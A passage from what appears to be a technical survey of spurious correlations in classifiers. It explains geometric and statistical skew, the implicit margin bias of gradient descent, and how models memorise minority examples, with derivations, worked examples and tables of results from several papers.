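For the third condition, suppose shape and background always sum to 1 for cows and to −1 for camels. With backgrounds of $\pm0.5$, a cow's shape measures 0.5 on grass and 1.5 on sand. A classifier that uses only shape needs a weight of 2 to give every animal a margin of at least 1. Weights of 1 on both features achieve the same margin with a smaller norm, 1.41 instead of 2, so the max-margin classifier relies on the background as much as on the shape.

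High-dimensional spurious features cause a larger imbalance. Suppose 10,000 binary features each agree with the label slightly more than 60% of the time, independently of one another. Nagarajan and colleagues' bound then implies that, with high probability, the norm of the weights on these features is at least ten times the weight on a single perfect invariant feature.

In the example of mixed inputs, the classifier receives $x_{\text{inv}}$ and $x_{\text{inv}} + x_{\text{sp}}$, where $x_{\text{inv}} = \pm1$ and $x_{\text{sp}} = \pm0.5$ in training. The second input always has the right sign in training, and the max-margin weights are 0.8 and 0.4. The score is therefore $1.2\,x_{\text{inv}} + 0.4\,x_{\text{sp}}$, which has the wrong sign if $x_{\text{sp}}$ has the opposite sign to $x_{\text{inv}}$ and a magnitude above 3.

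### The four-point dataset

The simplest task that meets all five conditions has one invariant feature, equal to the label, and one spurious feature, equal to $yB$ with probability $p$ and to $-yB$ otherwise. The data then occupy only four points, and the max-margin classifier minimises $w_{\text{inv}}^2 + w_{\text{sp}}^2$ subject to two constraints:

$$w_{\text{inv}} + B\,w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1 \;\text{(majority)}, \qquad w_{\text{inv}} - B\,w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1 \;\text{(minority)}.$$

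Adding the constraints gives $w_{\text{inv}} \ge 1$, so the smallest-norm solution is $w_{\text{inv}} = 1$ and $w_{\text{sp}} = 0$. The probability $p$ does not appear, because one cow on sand imposes the same constraint as a million. The minority group's constraint disappears only when the group is empty, and with $B = 1$ both weights then become 0.5.

The four-point example therefore predicts that reliance on the background will jump from zero to a half when the last minority example disappears. But on the MNIST version of the task, test accuracy fell steadily as the correlation rose. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the difference to the variation of real invariant features within a class and to training that stops after a finite time, neither of which is present in the max-margin solution for the four points.

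### Why gradient descent leads to large margins

ERM is defined as minimising a loss, with no explicit reference to margins. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) connects the two for linear classifiers on *linearly separable* data, meaning data that some linear classifier labels without error. On such data the log loss has no minimum at any finite weights, because larger margins always lower it, so gradient descent increases the weights for ever, though only their direction affects the predicted labels.

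The argument is easiest with the exponential loss, $e^{-y\,w\cdot x}$, which behaves like the log loss when margins are large. Under continuous-time gradient descent the weights change at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \sum_i e^{-y_i\,w\cdot x_i}\,y_i x_i .$$

Each example pulls the weights towards itself with a force that shrinks exponentially as its margin grows. An example with a margin of 5 pulls about 150 times as hard as one with a margin of 10. If the weights double, the margins become 10 and 20, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margins, the *support vectors*, have any noticeable influence. The direction of the weights becomes a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients, which is the condition that defines the max-margin classifier.

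Soudry and colleagues prove that for any separable dataset, any starting point and any sufficiently small fixed step size,

$$w(t) = \hat w \ln t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ is the max-margin solution and the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows no faster than $\ln\ln t$. For almost all datasets the remainder stays bounded. The direction then approaches that of $\hat w$ at a rate of only $1/\ln t$, while the loss falls as $1/t$. The loss can therefore be tiny while the direction is still far from its limit.

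The 2022 survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* uses this result to explain why trained classifiers do well on new data, since standard bounds guarantee a low error for classifiers with large margins. Those bounds assume that the new data come from the training distribution. When the background changes, the preference for large margins can reduce accuracy.

### Geometric skew

Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest-norm weights on the invariant features alone that give every training example a margin of 1, and let $w_{\text{min}}$ be the smallest-norm weights on those features that do so for just the minority group. Fitting a few of the examples never requires a larger norm than fitting all of them, and Nagarajan and colleagues observed that on MNIST it requires a much smaller one. They fitted max-margin classifiers to 50,000 random features of each digit, and the norm kept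 growing as they added training examples, up to 6,400. They saw the same pattern on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. They call the gap between $\|w_{\text{min}}\|$ and $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ a *geometric skew*.

Because of this gap, using the background can reduce the norm. With $B = 1$, a weight of 1 on the background gives every majority example a margin of 1 without shape. It also subtracts 1 from the margin of every minority example, so shape must contribute 2 to each of those margins, which the weights $2w_{\text{min}}$ do. The total norm is $\sqrt{1 + 4\|w_{\text{min}}\|^2}$. If this is less than $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$, the max-margin classifier cannot use only shape.

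The construction also requires that the weights fitted to the minority do not misclassify majority examples, so the full theorem uses weights that classify both groups correctly. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these weights had nearly the same norm as weights fitted to the minority alone.

Theorem 1, in its informal version, puts limits on the background weight for any easy task with $B = 1$. With $\kappa = \|w_{\text{min}}\| / \|w_{\text{all}}\|$,

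$$1 - 2\sqrt{\kappa} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac1\kappa - 1 .$$

To get the lower limit, suppose the background weight is below 1. The background then adds at most $w_{\text{sp}}$ to any margin, shape must supply the remaining $1 - w_{\text{sp}}$, and this takes a norm of at least $(1 - w_{\text{sp}})\|w_{\text{all}}\|$. That cannot exceed the norm of the construction above, so

$$w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1 - \frac{\sqrt{1 + 4\|w_{\text{min}}\|^2}}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}.$$

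When the norms are large, this is close to $1 - 2\kappa$, which is stronger than the printed bound. The upper limit comes from the minority group, where shape must contribute $1 + w_{\text{sp}}$. This requires a norm of at least $(1 + w_{\text{sp}})\|w_{\text{min}}\|$, and the total norm can't exceed $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$.

As the correlation strengthens, the minority group shrinks, $\kappa$ falls towards 0, and the lower limit rises towards 1. As the correlation disappears, the groups become equally hard to fit, $\kappa$ approaches 1, and the upper limit falls to 0. This matches the gradual decline on MNIST. The four points could not reproduce that decline because their $\kappa$ stays at 1 as long as any minority example remains.

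### A worked example

Suppose the shape of every majority animal lies at a distance of 0.5 from the boundary and that of every minority animal at a distance of 2, so that $y\,x_{\text{inv}}$ is 0.5 or 2. The background is $\pm1$. Using only shape requires a weight of 2, because the majority animals are so close to the boundary. The max-margin classifier has to satisfy

$$0.5\,w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1, \qquad 2\,w_{\text{inv}} - w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1.$$

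At the solution both constraints hold with equality, so every training example has a margin of exactly 1. This gives $w_{\text{inv}} = 0.8$ and $w_{\text{sp}} = 0.6$. The norm is $\sqrt{0.64 + 0.36} = 1$, half that of the shape-only classifier. If a majority animal now appears on the other background, its score for the correct label changes from $0.4 + 0.6 = 1$ to $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$, and the classifier gets it wrong. The shape-only classifier would still have a margin of 1 on this animal.

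The same calculation for other distances gives $w_{\text{sp}} = (1-\kappa)/(1+\kappa)$, provided both groups contain support vectors. In the table, the minority stays at distance 2 while the majority moves closer to the boundary.

| Majority distance | $\kappa$ | Lower limit in Theorem 1 | Background weight | Upper limit in Theorem 1 | Majority score after the background flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
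| 1.8 | 0.9 | none | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | none | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.60 | 3 | −0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 9 | −0.64 |

The classifier mislabels the majority animals after a flip when the minority is more than three times as far from the boundary. Theorem 1 gives the right direction of change but only loosely bounds its size. In the row for 0.5, its bounds are 0 and 3. The sharper inequality from the proof raises the lower bound to 0.29 in that row and to 0.72 in the last. Nagarajan and colleagues say they did not intend the bounds to be numerically tight.

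### Where the gap in norms comes from

The worked example breaks the third condition, which requires shape and background to be independent given the label, because its majority animals are harder to recognise than its minority animals. In an easy task, both groups come from the same distribution of shapes, so any gap between them must come from the difference in the number of examples. Nagarajan and colleagues take the growth of norms with sample size as given, though they suspect that it happens because a larger sample contains more of the rare, difficult examples.

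A calculation with a Gaussian shape feature shows how this could work. Let $y\,x_{\text{inv}}$ have mean 4 and variance 1 in both groups, so shape is wrong about 3 times in 100,000. Among 900 majority animals, the one nearest the boundary lies at about 0.79 on average, and among 100 minority animals at about 1.49. Putting these averages into the formula gives a background weight of 0.31. With 990 majority and 10 minority animals, the distances are about 0.76 and 2.46, and the weight is 0.53.

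If shapes are instead spread evenly between 1 and 7, the nearest animal in each group lies close to 1, and with 900 and 100 animals the background weight is only about 0.03.

In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) proved theorems about this contrast using extreme value theory, the branch of probability that describes the largest and smallest values in a sample. Their groups have equal spread around four different centres, and the spurious feature varies continuously, so the fourth condition does not hold. If the most extreme majority example lies far enough beyond the most extreme minority example, the max-margin classifier converges to the one that would be ideal if the minority group did not exist. Gaussian groups can meet this requirement. For uniformly distributed groups, which have no tails, the max-margin classifier converges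 to the one that uses only the invariant feature.

These theorems supply a condition that Theorem 1 leaves out, as Chaudhuri and colleagues point out, but the reliance they establish can be slight. In their Gaussian example, with $n$ majority examples and $\sqrt n$ minority examples, the condition holds only when the ideal weight on the spurious feature is less than about 12% of the weight on the invariant one. A spurious weight this small causes errors mainly in the tails of the minority group.

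The same limitation applies to the calculation with 990 and 10 animals. The classifier makes mistakes on unusual backgrounds only when $x_{\text{inv}}$ is within about 0.85 of the boundary, which is true of fewer than one animal in a thousand. Accuracy drops sharply only if most test examples have margins close to the smallest training margin. Nagarajan and colleagues assume that they do when they conclude that a background weight near 1 makes a classifier highly vulnerable, because flipping the background then changes a margin of about 1 to about −1. The assumption is plausible for their MNIST classifier, which has 50,000 features and at most 6,400 examples, but it is false for a single Gaussian feature.

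Chaudhuri and colleagues also tested the effect of balancing the groups by retraining only a network's final linear layer on a subset with groups of equal size. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. When they used only the four main directions of variation in the features, it rose from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. Histograms of the Waterbirds features had visible tails. Balancing the groups removes both the geometric skew and the correlation itself, so these results do not show how much of the gain comes from geometry.

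### Geometric skew in networks and other data

Neural networks have no simple equivalent of the max-margin norm, so Nagarajan and colleagues measured how far a network's weights moved from their starting values. This distance grew with the number of training examples on MNIST and, with a fixed learning rate, on CIFAR-10. It levelled off with the Adam optimiser and a decaying learning rate. They therefore offer the geometric argument as an informal explanation for networks.

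In one of several tests on image tasks, they drew coloured lines through CIFAR-10 images, with a different combination of colours for each of the ten classes. Half of the training images had the combination for their own class, and the rest had one of the other nine. A residual network lost at least 10 percentage points of accuracy when the correlation between colours and class changed.

In another experiment, they tinted photographs of cats and dogs blue or green without regard to the animal, so colour and label were uncorrelated. About 20 of the 18,000 training images were greenish and the rest bluish. Accuracy still fell by at least 20 points when all the test images were greenish. The drop is explained by the difference between the blue and green channels. In a bluish image, this difference is a copy of the photograph at about 90% of its original strength, while in a greenish image it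 is a negative of that copy. A classifier that recognises cats partly from the difference does well on almost all training images but is misled by greenish ones. Accuracy fell less when a tenth of the training images were greenish.

A third task violated the last of the five conditions. Nagarajan and colleagues drew a line across the third colour channel of every CIFAR-10 image, whatever its class, then made the line brighter at test time. Accuracy fell by at least 27 points. After they removed the original picture from that channel, leaving only the line, changing the line's brightness no longer affected accuracy. This is good evidence that the network had learned to use the picture in that channel and could not separate it from the line.

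They also tested a linear classifier on an obesity dataset with 20 features describing people's bodies and habits. Use of public transport was almost unrelated to the label in the original data, and the max-margin classifier gave it less than 1% of the total weight norm. They then selected 581 people for whom the feature agreed with the label and 10 for whom it did not, and its share of the norm rose to 12%. The classifier was 99.5% accurate on test cases where the feature agreed with the label and 57.2% accurate where it disagreed. The norm needed to fit the data with the other features also grew with sample size, as the theory requires.

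### Statistical skew

On the four points there is no geometric skew, and gradient descent eventually ignores the background. But "eventually" can be a very long time. With $B = 1$, the exponential loss and weights that start at zero, Nagarajan and colleagues solve the whole course of training exactly. The loss is

$$L = e^{-w_{\text{inv}}}\left(p\,e^{-w_{\text{sp}}} + (1-p)\,e^{w_{\text{sp}}}\right).$$

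At the start, all the exponentials equal 1. Gradient descent then increases $w_{\text{inv}}$ at a rate of 1 and $w_{\text{sp}}$ at a rate of $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, which is 0.8 if nine animals in ten stand on their usual background. The sum and the difference of the weights follow separate equations, with the solutions

$$w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{sp}} = \ln(1 + 2pt), \qquad w_{\text{inv}} - w_{\text{sp}} = \ln(1 + 2(1-p)t).$$

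Subtracting these gives

$$w_{\text{sp}}(t) = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1 + 2pt}{1 + 2(1-p)t} \;\longrightarrow\; \tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The background weight rises to this value and stays there. Reliance on the background declines only because the weight on shape keeps growing, roughly as $\ln t$, so the ratio of the two weights falls as $1/\ln t$. Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect a *statistical skew* because it depends on the number of examples at each point, not on where the points lie. The table shows the ratio $w_{\text{sp}}/w_{\text{inv}}$.

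| Training time $t$ | $p = 0.6$ | $p = 0.9$ | $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

For large $t$, the loss is about $1/t$. With $p = 0.99$, the background's weight is still 19% of the shape's weight when the loss has fallen to one millionth.

With these weights, the classifier never misclassifies an animal on an ordinary background, even after a flip, because $w_{\text{inv}}$ always exceeds $w_{\text{sp}}$. It can misclassify one when the background is stronger than in training. For the camel in front of the far greener field, where the background measures 3, the classifier is right only once $w_{\text{sp}}/w_{\text{inv}}$ falls below one third. The ratio reaches that point at $t = 35$ for $p = 0.9$, at $t = 4{,}850$ for $p = 0.99$ and at about $t = 500{,}000$ for $p = 0.999$.

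Theorem 2 extends the result to any easy task in which the majority and minority groups contain the same invariant features. In its informal version, under the exponential loss,

$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{1+p}{1+\sqrt{p(1-p)}}}{\ln t}\right) \le \frac{w_{\text{sp}}(t)\,B}{|w_{\text{inv}}(t)\cdot x_{\text{inv}}|} \le O\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln t}\right).$$

The symbols $\Omega$ and $O$ mean "at least" and "at most" up to a constant factor. The middle term compares the background's contribution to the score with that of the invariant features. The upper bound holds because the background weight is bounded, while the invariant features' contribution grows as $\ln t$ by Soudry and colleagues' theorem. The background weight starts at zero and can't pass $\frac{1}{2B}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where the pull of the majority equals that of the minority and the weight stops growing.

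Both bounds are zero when $p = 0.5$ and increase with $p$. Only the upper bound increases without limit as $p$ approaches 1, because the logarithm in the lower bound never exceeds $\ln 2$. The theorem alone therefore does not prove that convergence slows without limit as the correlation strengthens, although the exact solution for the four points shows that it does in that case.

### Duplicating the majority ten to one

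Ordinary training combines both skews. Nagarajan and colleagues isolated the statistical one by duplicating examples, which changes how much each example influences the weights but not the geometry of the data. They made two copies of each of 30,000 MNIST images and gave one copy a spurious channel that agreed with the label and the other a channel that disagreed. These 60,000 images formed a control set with neither skew. They then repeated the images whose channel agreed with the label until these outnumbered the others ten to one, for a total of 330,000 images.

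A fully connected network trained on the duplicated set was less accurate than one trained on the control set when the strength of the spurious channel or its correlation with the label changed. The duplicated set was larger, so the network also received more weight updates in each pass through the data. According to the theory, longer training should have reduced reliance on the spurious channel, so the extra updates don't explain the lower accuracy.

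Nagarajan and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 distinct images and the coloured lines. The control set contained each image once with each of the ten colour combinations, for a total of 50,000. The other set added copies of the majority images to reach 455,000. Again the network trained on the duplicated set was less robust. But the control network was not fully robust either, although its training set had no skew of either kind. They suspect that this has other causes, specific to neural networks.

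For the linear classifier on the obesity data, they compared two sets of 500 examples. The majority group was 75% of one set and 85% of the other, and its extra examples were copies. After 10,000 passes through the data, far more than the classifier needed to fit every example, the spurious weight was still approaching its limit. It did so more slowly in the set with the larger majority.

### Remedies that the two skews suggest

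If each training example is labelled with its background, developers can repeat minority examples until the groups are equal in number. This removes the statistical skew but not the geometric skew, because repeated examples add no constraints. To address the geometric skew, Nagarajan and colleagues propose multiplying the margins of minority examples by a small constant before maximising the smallest margin. The minority is then as hard to fit as the majority, and using the background no longer reduces the weight norm.

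They also suggest weight decay, a penalty on the squared norm of the weights, because it makes gradient descent converge much faster. But a fixed penalty also changes the solution, which limits the benefit. On the four points with $p = 0.9$, adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the exponential loss leaves a weight ratio of 0.27 for $\lambda = 0.01$ and 0.14 for $\lambda = 0.0001$. Unpenalised training reaches nearly the same ratios at $t = 1/\lambda$. As with ridge regression, reliance on the spurious feature disappears only as the penalty goes to zero.

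Changing the step size is more effective in theory. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that for linear models with the exponential loss, steps that grow to compensate for the vanishing gradients improve the rate from $1/\ln t$ to $\ln t/\sqrt t$. At $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, the expression $1/\ln t$ is 0.07 and $\ln t/\sqrt t$ is 0.014. The persistence of statistical skew is therefore partly a consequence of using small, fixed steps. (Fading gradients also play a part in gradient starvation, a related explanation in which learning one feature slows the learning of others.)

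### How far the argument reaches

Because both upper bounds fall to zero when the corresponding skew disappears, Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that the skews are necessary for failure as well as sufficient. This conclusion applies only to linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on tasks that meet the five conditions. Each broken condition adds another way to fail, and the CIFAR-10 control shows that a network can rely on the spurious feature with neither skew present. Even where the skews are sufficient, a small skew guarantees only a small amount of reliance. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) uses both results to justify assuming that a linear classifier trained for finitely many steps gives the spurious feature some weight. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the classifier's accuracy will collapse.

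The link between gradient descent and large margins has limits. Soudry and colleagues found that momentum leaves the final direction unchanged but that Adam, a widely used optimiser, reaches a different one. Nacson and colleagues prove that losses whose tails shrink too slowly do not lead to the max-margin classifier either. For deep networks, Soudry and colleagues prove this link only in special cases, such as training a single layer after the pattern of active units has stopped changing. They saw similar behaviour in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where the norm of the final layer doubled between 50 and 4,000 passes through the data while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

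Puli and colleagues later proved a stronger result for one family of linear tasks. The invariant feature equals the label exactly, as in the four-point dataset, but the spurious feature has a larger scale and the input also contains many coordinates of pure noise. If the minority group is small enough and the spurious feature's scale is large enough, the spurious feature contributes more to the max-margin classifier's score than the invariant feature does, so accuracy on new minority examples is at most 50%. This can happen even when the input has fewer dimensions than there are training examples. The result differs from the four-point case because the classifier can use the noise to fit the minority examples individually and the spurious feature to fit the rest.

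## How models use the spurious feature and memorise the exceptions

A photograph contains many details unrelated to the kind of animal or the background, such as a notch in one cow's ear. These details don't predict the label in new photographs, but they can identify individual examples in a training set. A classifier can therefore label most animals by their background and correct its mistakes on the exceptions by putting weight on details unique to each one. It then makes no training errors, and its weights can have a smaller norm than those of a classifier that uses shape. A new cow on sand has none of the memorised details, so the classifier labels it by the background and gets it wrong.

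### What it costs to memorise an example

Suppose each input contains shape, background and a vector $\delta$ of $d$ independent standard normal numbers, unrelated to the label. When $d$ is large, the squared length of $\delta$ is close to $d$, and the vectors of two different examples are nearly perpendicular. To raise the margin of example $i$ by $m$, a classifier can add $(m/d)\,y_i\delta_i$ to its weights. This adds only $m^2/d$ to the squared norm and barely changes the score of any other example.

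Let shape equal the label and let the background be $\pm B$ with $B = 10$. There are $n = 1{,}000$ training examples, of which $k = 10$ are in the minority, and $d = 10{,}000$. Giving every example a margin of 1 has these approximate costs:

| Method | Squared norm |
|---|---|
| Shape alone | 1 |
| Noise alone, memorising every example | $n/d = 0.1$ |
| Background for the majority, noise for the minority | $1/B^2 + 4k/d = 0.014$ |

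The last row contains a factor of 4 because the background lowers each minority example's margin by 1, so the noise has to add 2. This is a case of geometric skew, since fitting ten examples through noise requires a much smaller norm than fitting a thousand.

The max-margin classifier combines all three methods. If the noise vectors were exactly perpendicular, it would minimise $w_{\text{inv}}^2 + w_{\text{sp}}^2$ plus $1/d$ times the sum of the squared amounts that noise must add to each margin. The next table gives the solutions for different minority sizes.

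| Minority examples in 1,000 | Shape's contribution to the score | Background's contribution | Error on new minority examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.88 | almost 100% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.70 | almost 100% |
| 400 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 61% |
| 500 | 0.09 | 0 | 38% |

When the groups are the same size, the classifier ignores the background but still gets 38% of new examples wrong, because most of its margin on each training example comes from noise. Memorisation therefore causes errors even without a spurious feature. When the groups are imbalanced, the errors fall mostly on the minority.

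### Larger models and higher minority error

A model is *overparameterised* if it has more than enough adjustable weights to fit every training example. Sagawa and colleagues varied model size to see how it affects worst-group error. In their main experiments, they used a weighted version of ERM that divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training data, so that all groups count equally.

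This reweighting, like collecting equal numbers of each animal on each background, means that the best classifier gains no accuracy from using the background, provided that the two features' errors are independent. Any remaining reliance on the background must have another cause.

| | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Model | ten-layer residual network, width 1 to 96 | logistic regression on 1 to 10,000 random features |
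| Best worst-group test error | 25.6%, at width 1 | 26.6%, with 90 features |
| Worst-group training error of that model | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Worst-group test error of models with no training error | over 60% | at least 42.4% |

Average test error fell as the models grew. The largest models had their highest test error on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, even though they labelled every training example in those groups correctly.

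Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every model size, above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds. Reweighting reduced this error in small models but not in larger ones.

To find out which properties of the data matter, Sagawa and colleagues built synthetic inputs from 100 noisy measurements of the label and 100 of the spurious attribute. Averaging the label measurements predicts the label correctly 84.1% of the time, while averaging the attribute measurements predicts that attribute almost perfectly. With 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority, the lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, from a model too small to fit all the data, while the error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. When the researchers replaced the measurements of the spurious attribute with noise centred on zero, a large model did best.

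They then varied the majority's share of the data and the *spurious-to-core information ratio*, $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2/\sigma_{\text{sp}}^2$, which is high when the spurious measurements are less noisy than the core ones. Larger models had higher worst-group error only when both quantities were high enough. When the groups were the same size, the large models did better than all the small ones.

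Sagawa and colleagues explain this by the number of examples a model must memorise. In the synthetic data, a rule based on the spurious attribute misclassifies the 300 minority examples. The best rule based on the noisy invariant measurements misclassifies about 476 examples across both groups. A training method that favours memorising fewer examples would therefore produce a model that uses the spurious attribute. By this rough count, it would favour the invariant measurements instead if the minority exceeded about 16% of the data.

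### Why reweighting has no effect in the end

Reweighting multiplies an example's gradient by a constant, but the gradient also shrinks exponentially as the example's margin grows. If minority examples count nine times as much, their margins need to be only $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ larger to cancel the factor of nine. When all the margins are around 100, a difference of 2.2 hardly changes the direction of the weights. On separable data, a linear classifier therefore approaches the same max-margin solution with or without reweighting.

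A small model cannot separate the training data, so its margins stay finite and the group weights still affect the solution. A strong penalty on the squared norm of the parameters also prevents a large model from fitting every training example. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, this penalty lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models but raised their average error. A small model still had the lowest worst-group error on CelebA and the synthetic data.

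### A theorem for noisy invariant features

Random features are hard to analyse, so Sagawa and colleagues prove their theorem for a linear classifier with one invariant feature, one spurious feature and $N$ noise coordinates:

$$x_{\text{inv}} \sim \mathcal N(y, \sigma_{\text{core}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{sp}} \sim \mathcal N(a, \sigma_{\text{sp}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal N\big(0, \tfrac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{N} I_N\big).$$

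The spurious attribute $a$ equals $y$ in the majority. The weight vector on the noise coordinates is a sum $\sum_i \alpha_i x_{\text{noise},i}$ over the training examples, and example $i$ counts as memorised if $|\alpha_i|$ exceeds a fixed threshold. For large $N$, memorising an example affects its own score and almost no other.

The main step of the proof compares the norms of two kinds of classifier that fit the training data. A classifier that uses the spurious feature but not the invariant one has to memorise only the minority examples, so its squared norm can be as low as a constant plus a multiple of $n_{\min}/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$. Because the invariant feature is noisy in both groups, a classifier that ignores the spurious feature must memorise a fixed fraction of all the examples, and its squared norm is at least a multiple of $n/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$. When the minority is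 small enough, the classifier that uses the spurious feature can therefore fit the data with a smaller norm. The full proof extends the comparison to classifiers that use both features.

The theorem states that, with high probability and for large enough $N$, the max-margin classifier's worst-group error is at least two thirds. In a comparable setting with no noise coordinates and unlimited data, minimising the reweighted loss gives a worst-group error below one quarter. The theorem's conditions are extreme, because at most one example in 2,001 can belong to the minority and the minority must have at least 100 examples. The training set therefore needs more than 200,000 examples. The theorem proves that the mechanism can cause failure, but the evidence that it does so at a 90% majority comes from the simulations.

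### A theorem for a perfect invariant feature

This proof depends on noise in the invariant feature, which forces a classifier that uses shape to memorise as well. Puli and colleagues remove that noise. In their data,

$$x = [\,B z,\; y,\; \delta\,], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal N(0, I_{d-2}),$$

where $z$ is the spurious feature and equals the label with probability $\rho$. The second coordinate is the label itself, so a classifier can give every example the same margin by using that coordinate alone.

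Let $k$ be the number of minority examples among $n$. Theorem 1 states that there are constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $N_0$ such that, whenever

$$n > N_0, \qquad 0 < k < \frac{n}{10}, \qquad d \ge C_1 k \ln(3n), \qquad B > C_2\sqrt{d/k},$$

the max-margin classifier satisfies $B w_{\text{sp}} > w_{\text{inv}}$ with probability at least $1 - 1/(3n)$. In other words, the spurious feature contributes more to the score than the invariant one.

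The proof first constructs a classifier that ignores the invariant feature. Its noise weights are $w_{\text{noise}} = \gamma\sum_{i \in \min} y_i\delta_i$. For a minority example $j$, the sum contains that example's own vector, so the margin gains $\gamma\|\delta_j\|^2 \approx \gamma d$. For a majority example, the sum contains only unrelated vectors. Each of the $k$ products has mean zero and standard deviation $\sqrt d$, so together they disturb the margin by about $\gamma\sqrt{kd}$. The gain is proportional to $d$ and the disturbance only to $\sqrt d$. With $\gamma = 2/d$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 10$, minority margins rise by 2 and majority margins typically move by 0.06. The squared norm is close to

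$$\frac{1}{B^2} + \frac{4k}{d}.$$

The proof also needs a minimum norm for classifiers that rely at least as much on the invariant feature, those with $w_{\text{inv}} \ge B w_{\text{sp}}$. Averaging the margins of all $k$ minority examples and $9k$ majority examples gives a short way to see where it comes from. The spurious contributions partly cancel, leaving $0.8\,B w_{\text{sp}}$. Since every margin is at least 1,

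$$1 \le w_{\text{inv}} + 0.8\,B w_{\text{sp}} + w_{\text{noise}}\cdot\bar\delta \le 1.8\,w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{noise}}\cdot\bar\delta,$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average of the $10k$ noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. Averaging shrinks its length to about $\sqrt{d/(10k)}$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\|w\|^2 \ge \frac{1}{1.8^2 + d/(10k)},$$

which is close to $10k/d$ when $d$ is much larger than $k$. Puli and colleagues obtain a slightly weaker bound through convex duality. A classifier that relies on the spurious feature can achieve about $4k/d + 1/B^2$, which is lower if $B$ is large enough.

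When $B$ is large, the model can use the spurious feature with only a small weight on it. When $d$ is large relative to $k$, the model can memorise the minority with a small weight norm and little disturbance to the majority. Keeping the minority below a tenth of the data ensures that memorising examples from both groups would require a larger norm.

The constants make the theorem hard to apply to real datasets. Working through the proof gives $C_1 \approx 5.6$ million, so with 1,000 examples, even one minority example would require about 45 million dimensions. Puli and colleagues also derive a corollary in which the classifier isn't overparameterised. If $d = \tau n$ with $\tau < 1$, the result still holds as long as

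$$k < n \cdot \min\left\{\frac1{10},\; \frac{\tau}{C_1\ln(3n)}\right\}.$$

With this constant, the corollary applies to a training set containing any minority examples only if the set has at least about 110 million examples in total. It proves that memorisation doesn't require more weights than examples, but it doesn't prove that memorisation occurs with training sets of ordinary size.

The simulation from the opening section provides that evidence. It had 1,000 training examples, about a tenth of them exceptions, with 300 dimensions and $B = 10$. Training accuracy was 100%, but test accuracy was under 40% and was still that low after 50,000 passes through the data, when the training loss was about $10^{-9}$. On the test data, the linear classifier was right on about 90% of the examples where the spurious feature agreed with the label and about 30% of the others. The 298 noise coordinates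 are enough to fit about 100 exceptions but too few to fit all 1,000 examples separately.

A network with one hidden layer of 200 units, trained on 3,000 examples with 100 dimensions, also stayed below 40% test accuracy. In a linear experiment with 800 dimensions, a very small weight penalty raised accuracy only to about 50%, and larger penalties gave lower accuracy than no penalty. Puli and colleagues suggest that a tight limit on the norm favours the spurious feature because the feature's large scale lets a small weight have a large effect.

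### Signs of memorisation in deep networks

Researchers cannot identify a set of noise coordinates in a deep network, so they look for memorisation indirectly. *FairDropout* (2025) does this by switching off neurons in a network trained by ERM on CelebA. Switching off a few neurons was enough to change the network's prediction for a minority example, while majority examples required more. Switching off the neurons most critical to minority examples also reduced worst-group training accuracy less than switching off those critical to other examples. This smaller drop would make sense if the neurons critical to minority examples served single examples. The smaller number of neurons needed to change a minority prediction is weaker evidence of memorisation on its own, because minority examples may simply have smaller margins.

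*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports a similar contrast. Its tests on particular parts of deep networks reduced accuracy substantially for minority groups but very little for majority groups. This suggests that the networks fit the minority through a small part of the model. That part could hold memorised examples or a general rule for a rare group, and only performance on new minority examples can distinguish the two.

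In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) describe how, once a network has memorised the exceptions, its training loss is almost zero, so training no longer pushes it to learn a pattern that would also work for them. They propose using predictions on held-out examples to detect memorisation and adjust the network's scores during training. The speed of memorisation may also vary within a group. In a simplified data model, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives that majority examples' margins always grow more slowly over time, while a minority example's margin can grow faster and faster if the spurious part of its input is strong enough.

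### When every learned classifier that fits the data fails

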